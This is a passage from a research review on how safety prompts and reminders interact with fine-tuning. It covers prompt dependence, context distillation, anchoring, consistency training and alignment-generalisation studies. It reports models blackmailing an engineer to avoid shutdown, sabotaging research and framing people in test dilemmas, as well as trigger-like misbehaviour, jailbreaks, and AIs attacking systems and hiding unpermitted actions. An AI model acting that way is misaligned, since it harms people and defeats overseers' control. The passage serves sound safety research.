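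After training with the safety prompt, the model behaved more safely without the prompt than with it, so it did not depend on the prompt. In the terms of the two-by-two test, the reminder gap was +10 points after plain training and −11 points after training with the safety prompt, so the prompt went from improving safety to reducing it. Training-induced dependence was −4 points, meaning that leaving the prompt in the training examples made unprompted behaviour slightly safer.

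The researchers recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use. Maths accuracy was 30.0% with this method, compared with 33.5% when the prompt was present during both fine-tuning and use. Stopping training early gave a worse balance between safety and accuracy.

### Why the prompt stopped working

This probably happened because the safety prompt was irrelevant to the maths answers. Training paired it thousands of times with replies that simply did what the user asked, so nothing in that training reinforced the model's use of the prompt.

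The prompt seems to have become a cue for doing whatever the user asks. A model that had only learned to ignore the prompt should give harmful answers equally often with and without it, but this one doesn't. In the two-weight model, the general tendency $b$ is about 2.6 after this training and the prompt's effect $r$ is about −1.1, whereas plain training leaves $r$ at about +2.4.

The same thing happened with another template, which put a stock introduction unrelated to safety before each request. After maths training with that template, the model gave harmful answers 46% of the time when the introduction was present and 8% of the time under the plain template. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar but much smaller effect in GPT-4o. They trained a misaligned version on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, which brought misaligned answers close to zero under ordinary prompts. Under a coding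 prompt that resembled the original bad data, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%.

After training with Meta's prompt, switching to a self-reminder at deployment worked no better than using no reminder, although the self-reminder worked very well after plain training. Training with one reminder apparently also weakens other text that asks for the same thing.

If irrelevance is the cause, adding examples in which the prompt matters should help. The researchers added 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies to the maths data. With the safety prompt in both training and testing, harmful answers to the 400 requests fell from 15.75% to 2.5% in a single run. On 100 trickier requests that began like a maths problem and ended with something harmful, they fell from 38% to 12%. Training on the same mixture without the prompt and adding it at test time gave a rate of 4%. Practice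 at refusing also made the model safer without the prompt, so these results aren't clean evidence that irrelevance is the cause.

The result was different for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. After maths training with the safety prompt, 27% of its answers were harmful with the prompt and 36.25% without it. After plain training, the rates were 4.5% and 22.75%. Training with the prompt therefore made it less effective here too, but it still helped. Training-induced dependence, the difference between the two rates without the prompt, was 13.5 points.

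This is only weak evidence of dependence, because the GPT-3.5 figures come from one training run per template. In addition, the training replies were maths answers, so neither experiment tested training on replies that obey a rule stated just above them.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the safety-prompt comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest newer work is *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* by Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), who used small models from 2024. They trained each one to imitate a larger model on harmless requests, either in its usual chat format or as raw text without the markers between turns, and then tested it in the chat format.

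Training in the chat format did more damage than training on raw text. On one benchmark, Qwen 2.5 3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 17.7% to 30.8% after chat-format training, but only to 17.8% after raw-text training. On another, Gemma 2 2B's rate rose from 16.0% to 51.4% with the chat format and to 19.2% with raw text. Llama 3.2 3B got noticeably worse on the first benchmark with either format.

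Budathoki and colleagues suggest that models learn to link the chat markers with refusing harmful requests, and that a long run of harmless answers after those markers weakens the link. As a check, they compared the direction in each model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones before and after training. Raw-text training barely changed this direction (cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.99 with the original), while chat-format training changed it more (0.53 to 0.75).

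But training the Gemma model in the chat format also raised its rate of harmful answers on raw text, from 19.9% to 71.5%. And chat markers aren't instructions to be safe, so this is at best indirect evidence about reminders.

Keeping a reminder out of the training data doesn't guarantee that it will work later, either. *SaLoRA* (2025), a paper on preserving safety during fine-tuning, describes training several models on harmless general instructions and adding a self-reminder only at test time. In one setting, the reminder cut the rate of harmful answers from 23.7% to 11.7% for Llama 2 7B, but only from 11.7% to 10.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. It was more useful after a training method that preserved more of the original safety behaviour, cutting Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 2.9% to zero. This suggests that fine-tuning had damaged the behaviour the reminder was supposed to bring out.

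Narrow training can make models from 2025 much worse at following instructions. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), before training on a nutrition task, Qwen3-8B acknowledged 99.6% of queries that weren't about food, and this fell to 10.7% after training. The result doesn't show whether an instruction loses its effect faster when it appears in every training example.

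### Putting a distilled prompt back

Context distillation deletes the prompt from training, so one might expect the prompt to be harmless, if redundant, when a developer restores it. Wang and colleagues tested this in 14 configurations of model and task. The prompts gave guidance on medical questions, spotting harmful messages, two text games and maths. After on-policy distillation, the researchers compared each student's accuracy with and without the original prompt $c$. They also measured what they call harm,

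$$H = P(\text{wrong with } c \mid \text{right without } c),$$

the share of correct answers that the prompt overturns. They sort the results into three regimes:

- **Regime A:** the prompt lowers accuracy and overturns many correct answers. This happened in 8 of the 14 configurations.
- **Regime B:** the prompt still raises accuracy, which suggests that the student hasn't fully absorbed it.
- **Regime C:** accuracy is about the same either way, and the prompt overturns few correct answers.

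Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions is a clear case of Regime A. Before distillation, the prompt raised accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. Afterwards, it lowered the student's accuracy from 74.8% to 65.3%.

Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which only covers the student's behaviour *without* the prompt. The same weights determine how the student behaves with the prompt, but nothing in training checks that behaviour as the weights change. In the maths experiments with Llama 2, by contrast, the prompt was present throughout and the model was trained on the wrong response to it.

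The harm figures for the games and maths may partly reflect chance, because the models chose their outputs partly at random in those tasks. A student could win a game once and lose it the next time with an identical prompt. In one version of the game FrozenLake, harm was 41.2%, but the student lost 47.4% of all its games with the prompt, so chance could account for much of the harm. The medical and harmful-message tests didn't have this problem, because the models always chose the most probable next token.

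Each configuration also used a single training run. The prompts explained how to do a task, and a reminder to be honest might have a different effect.

### Holding the unprompted behaviour fixed

To prevent this degradation, Wang and colleagues add a second term to the distillation loss $L_{\text{distil}}$. They call the method No-Context Anchoring:

$$L = L_{\text{distil}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{sg}[p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)]\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)\Big].$$

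The new term measures how far the student's behaviour with the prompt is from its behaviour without it. The weight $\beta$ was 0.5 in most experiments. The stop-gradient operator, $\mathrm{sg}$, makes the training software treat its contents as a constant. In each update, this term therefore pulls the prompted behaviour towards the unprompted behaviour, not the reverse, while $L_{\text{distil}}$ still trains the student to work without the prompt. The divergence in this term is also the $K$ in the $\sqrt{K/2}$ bound, so reducing it limits how much the prompt can change the model's rule-following.

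Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. Three of the four game configurations account for about two-thirds of the total reduction. In the eight medical and harmful-message configurations, where chance isn't an issue, harm fell every time, from an average of 8.4% to 3.5%. Llama 3.2 3B's medical accuracy with the prompt rose from 65.3% to 75.3%, while its accuracy without the prompt barely changed.

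The stop-gradient seems to matter. When the researchers removed it, on the one task where they tried this, results were close to those of ordinary distillation. They also tried training the student to match the teacher both with and without the prompt, but accuracy with the prompt collapsed early in training and recovered slowly.

Anchoring makes sense only when the unprompted behaviour is the one worth keeping. In another FrozenLake configuration, a small student that learned from a larger teacher won 73.4% of games without the prompt and 86.5% with it. Anchoring cut the win rate with the prompt to 70.1% and raised the rate without it by only a point. A developer whose model follows a safety rule 90% of the time without a reminder and 98% with one could lose most of that eight-point benefit by anchoring too soon.

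Restoring a prompt doesn't always do damage. *Point of Order* (2025) found that models fine-tuned to imitate speakers at public meetings could keep their personas with a simplified system prompt. The paper suggests that very detailed prompts may clash with the style a model has learned, but the models still performed competitively with the full prompt.

### Different prompts in training and deployment

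A developer might train without reminders and deploy with them. The Llama 2 results support this choice if the training is for an unrelated skill, such as maths, because the reminder is then more likely to keep working. If the developer instead used the reminder to generate the training replies and then deleted it, the model may already behave as the reminder instructs, and adding it back could make things worse. The developer should test the finished model with and without the reminder, and keep it if it still helps. If it does harm, the developer can drop it or retrain with anchoring.

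Doing the reverse, training with reminders and deploying without them, carries the risk of dependence. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends including the instructions that worked best before fine-tuning in every training example, especially with fewer than 100 examples. It warns that a model may need more examples to learn well without them. (OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning platform, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*.)

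This advice and the advice to leave out the safety prompt mostly concern different kinds of instruction, although they look like opposites. An instruction to be sarcastic affects every reply in a dataset of sarcastic replies, so training encourages the model to keep using it, whereas a safety prompt affects almost nothing in a dataset of maths answers. OpenAI's approach should therefore preserve the instruction's effect, but it doesn't ensure that the behaviour persists without the instruction. In *Fine tuning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that a fine-tuned model behaved like its training data only when given the system prompt. The two-weight model predicts this result, though the complaint is a single anecdote with no measurements.

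Training can also make instructions more effective. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on two data mixtures, one of them designed to improve how models handle system prompts. The models followed precise instructions about equally well when these were outside the system message, but those trained on the system-prompt mixture did much better when the instructions were inside it. So a developer who plans to keep using reminders has a reason to train on some examples in which the reminder affects what the right reply is.

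## Which training methods make good behaviour hold without reminders?

Deleting reminders from the training examples stops a model from learning to rely on them, but the model may still misbehave in situations the examples didn't cover. A stricter test is to put the model in a very long or unfamiliar conversation where nothing in its context states the rule.

A method can meet only part of this standard. Context distillation, rephrased reminders and a cooldown can make a model less dependent on a reminder, while Ghost Attention helps it follow an instruction for longer. These results provide little evidence about whether the behaviour transfers to situations unlike the training examples.

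### Training on cases like the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes acted unethically in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this in Claude. The paper's main measure averages three tests, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In each test, the model works as an agent with a strong goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it.

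They think the main cause was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the scenario called the AI "Claude" than when it used another name. The name seems to have cued the trained character, although it isn't an instruction to behave well.

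The obvious fix was to train on similar dilemmas in which the assistant does the right thing. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved after training on different datasets.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, ordinary replies | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, replies written under extra instructions | about 30 million | 3% |
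| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The extra instructions included being transparent, opposing deception and leaving final decisions to humans. Anthropic deleted these instructions before training, so this was a form of context distillation. Every reply in the second and third rows avoided the unethical action, but the replies written under instructions were more likely to reason about why it was wrong. The ordinary replies often ignored the unethical option.

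This supports using an instruction to improve the replies and then deleting it, but it doesn't show what would have happened if Anthropic had left the instruction in.

Kutasov and colleagues did try leaving in a *bad* instruction, putting a prompt that told the model to "stop at nothing" to achieve its goals before very well-behaved replies. They reasoned that such a prompt makes misbehaviour more likely, so training on good replies after it reduces misbehaviour by more. The two-weight model predicts the same. If the prompt's initial effect $r$ is −3 and training stops when the log-odds with the prompt reach 4, the total has to rise by 7. The general tendency $b$ gets half of that rise and ends at 3.5, which means good behaviour 97% of the time without the prompt, compared with 62% after training with a helpful reminder whose initial effect was +3.

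### Why the improvement stayed narrow

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and had a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training.

The advice dataset did better in the audits with far less data. In its examples, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs, suggests ways to speed up approval, and says the people responsible for the grid should choose the threshold.

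Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only showing it the action. Their best evidence comes from the last step in making the advice data, when Claude rewrote each reply while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. A model trained on data made without that step misbehaved 19% of the time, instead of about 1%.

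But the rewriting could have improved the replies in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of giving reasons. The test-like dilemmas were also similar to one another, which may have been part of the problem. A model trained on thousands of them could learn to recognise that kind of scenario, much as Snell and colleagues' student model learned to recognise the type of text instead of the number that set its task. Advice about copyright disputes and power grids has fewer shared features for a model to learn to recognise.

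Training on data that resembles a test also makes the test less useful. A developer who looked only at Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate would have wrongly thought the problem was nearly solved.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic also trained models on documents instead of conversations. Some discussed the constitution in the style of blog posts, papers or podcast transcripts, and others were stories about AIs that behaved well. Many of the stories showed a character calmly handling a difficult but ordinary conversation, and none were about blackmail. Training on a large mixture of both kinds of document reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

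The improvement survived later reinforcement learning in a small Claude model. The researchers trained some copies of the model on the documents and left others without them, then put all the copies through reinforcement learning in environments that rewarded harmless behaviour. The copies trained on the documents continued to perform better.

The model didn't seem to have fully adopted the character it had read about. It answered questions about its values differently depending on whether they were worded with "Claude" or "you". Claude Opus 4.5 did the same.

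OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found a much weaker effect from a similar approach. Midtraining is extra training between pre-training and the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. OpenAI used a model similar to its o4-mini and compared three runs:

- one trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose the aligned action;
- one trained on 230,000 documents in which they choose the misaligned action;
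- one that skipped this stage.

OpenAI then gave all three models the same reasoning training, mostly on maths and code, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions about situations like those in the documents, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller on questions drawn from an AI safety textbook, and the harm from the bad examples tended to disappear with reasoning training.

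This pattern didn't hold on tests that were less similar to the documents. The model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples had similar scores on five of seven chat tests, and each did better on one of the other two. Both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped by making alignment a more prominent topic, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. On agent tests, the three models' average scores weren't significantly different.

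OpenAI's documents came to about 340 million tokens and Anthropic's largest sets were of similar size, so the amount of text doesn't explain why Anthropic's results were better. Anthropic's documents described a particular character and often said that Claude has it, while OpenAI's described choices by other AIs. Anthropic's later reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers, which makes it a harder test of whether the effect of the documents lasts.

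The studies' findings are also more consistent than their headlines suggest. OpenAI's models differed on two chat tests, one of which was a blackmail scenario where the model trained on good examples behaved better. OpenAI's result is a reason to doubt that such an improvement will extend to other situations by default.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training deals more directly with behaviour that depends on a cue. The developer takes a prompt $x$, makes a second version $\tau(x)$ with some added text, and trains the model to treat the two alike. In its simplest form, the quantity to minimise is

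$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[d\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(\tau(x))\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the part of the model's behaviour that should match and $d$ measures the difference. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compare several choices of $f_\theta$. At the level of outputs, the model answers the plain prompt and then trains to give the same answer when the extra text is there. The internal versions instead match the model's activations or its attention on the words that the two prompts share.

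In one experiment, the researchers tried to remove a trigger that earlier training had created. They fine-tuned three open models on dangerous advice about extreme sports, using inoculation prompts. Afterwards, the models almost never gave misaligned answers under ordinary conditions, but did so 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the researchers restored the training prompt.

The researchers then collected 200 answers that each model gave without the prompt, put the prompt back above them, and trained the model on the result for one pass. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero with the prompt and stayed near zero without it. The same amount of training on ordinary instructions helped only partly.

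The fix also worked on prompts the models hadn't been trained on. Paraphrases and indirect versions of the sports prompt produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. In models trained on bad medical or financial advice, the only prompt that still had much effect was one that openly asked for malicious behaviour.

A reminder improves behaviour, unlike a trigger for bad behaviour, so a developer would have to reverse the training used against triggers and teach the model to give its reminded answers without the reminder. Training it to give its unreminded answers when reminded could make it lose the benefit of the reminder, which is also the drawback of No-Context Anchoring.

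The model has to learn to give the same answers without a reminder that it gives with one, which is context distillation. Consistency training helps only if the behaviour it copies is good. Gautam and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reinforced a model's existing misalignment.

### Twenty rejections in a row

The same study has some of the better evidence on conversation length. A simulated user kept telling Gemma 3 27B that its answer was wrong, without explaining why, for up to 20 turns. By the last turn, the model's replies read as highly distressed in 62.4% of conversations about everyday requests and 89.3% of those about maths puzzles.

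Output-level consistency training reduced both figures to zero on new requests and puzzles. The model had learned to answer after a series of rejections roughly as it would have answered the original question. Its good behaviour held over 20 turns without any instruction in the context to stay calm, although 20 turns is short for a coding session.

The internal methods didn't work, leaving distress rates between 85% and 95%. These methods need matching text to compare in the two versions of a prompt. If the only change is a short phrase added to a question, the question itself appears in both versions, but most of a 20-turn argument has no counterpart in the original prompt.

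The successful training transferred badly to one other test. Gautam and colleagues gave the model facts that hinted at a notorious person, such as Hitler or Genghis Khan, and checked whether its answers became more extreme. Training raised the average alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after. The researchers think the model had learned to cooperate calmly with whatever the user wanted, including an implied request to play a role.

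This is a warning for anyone testing reminders, because a model trained to do without them in one position might respond differently if the text is moved. Other side effects were just as hard to predict. Output-level training against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) more than halved one measure of Gemma's sycophancy but left its vulnerability to one set of jailbreaks about the same.

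### Rewarding behaviour throughout a conversation

Reinforcement learning can train a model on the late turns of its own conversations. Like on-policy distillation, this gives the model practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to stay in character as a chat partner, a student or a patient in therapy. Without this training, models tended to lose the patient persona quickly. For example, a depressed patient might become cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist.

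The reward came from a judge model that compared each reply $r_t$ with the persona description $P$. The score for a conversation of $T$ replies is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t),$$

where $J$ is 1 if the reply fits the persona and 0 if it doesn't. The model received a reward at every turn and could see the whole conversation so far. Compared with the untrained model, the score rose by 58.5% for the chat partner, 20.6% for the student and 37.6% for the patient. Supervised fine-tuning did less well on all three. The tests used conversations of 10 to 60 turns, and scores stayed high in the longer ones.

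This is good evidence that the persona holds over long conversations, but not that it holds without instructions, because the persona description was in the model's context throughout. The researchers also reminded the model at every step to stay in its role when they generated conversations, and they don't report a comparison with and without those reminders.

The test also used personas from the existing set, so it doesn't show how the model would handle an unfamiliar one. The main score favours the trained model because the model was trained to increase it, but human ratings of ten conversations supported the result.

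A developer could adapt the method to a safety rule by showing the rule to the judge and hiding it from the model. Deliberative alignment already gives its reward model a policy that is hidden from the model being trained. Rewarding honest replies at turn 60, with no instruction in the context, would train the model to stay honest without reminders and in long conversations. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that people change, and their reward penalises a patient who has a good reason to feel better. Rewarding honesty would avoid this problem, because a model should be as honest at the end of a conversation as at the start.

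### How well does alignment training generalise?

By May 2026, Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. But in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

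This broad judgement about many kinds of training fits the results of Kutasov and colleagues better than it might seem. Training on test-like dilemmas generalised poorly, and training on the documents and stories without the advice data still left a 19% blackmail rate. Kutasov and colleagues also say their audits can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

Lindsey raises another concern, particularly for deliberative alignment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a safety rule doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning, a developer can't tell whether the model recalled it without writing it down or has stopped recalling it.

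In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each.

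These fixes probably carried over partly because the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three for privacy violations, for example. A trick that suits one benchmark is less likely to work on all of them. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems. Fixes carry over more easily to another test of deception than to a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought to test.

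### Combining methods

The table compares the methods by what researchers have tested. "Instruction absent" means the instruction used to produce the behaviour wasn't in the context during the test.

| Method | Instruction absent? | Long conversations | Unfamiliar situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context distillation | Yes | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Ghost Attention | No, stated once | Held for over 20 turns | Two examples |
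| Dilemmas like the test | Yes | No results by length | No improvement in audits |
| Advice about dilemmas | Yes | No results by length | Improved in audits |
| OpenAI's midtraining | Yes | No results by length | No consistent benefit |
| Output-level consistency training | Yes | Held for 20 turns | Mixed |
| Reinforcement learning for personas | No | Held for up to 60 turns | Existing personas only |

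None of these methods has good results in all three columns. The advice data comes closest for a rule such as honesty, but an improvement in audits doesn't guarantee good behaviour after hundreds of turns.

The evidence on combining methods is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents, high-quality conversations and varied reinforcement learning added up. The model's behaviour as an agent also improved faster when they added tools it didn't need and more varied system prompts to its chat-based safety training. Gautam and colleagues tried mixing different kinds of consistency training and running them one after another, but neither worked well. Kutasov and colleagues combined different sorts of training data, while Gautam and colleagues combined several versions of the same idea, so a developer may gain more from adding new situations than from adding another way to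 enforce consistency in the old ones.
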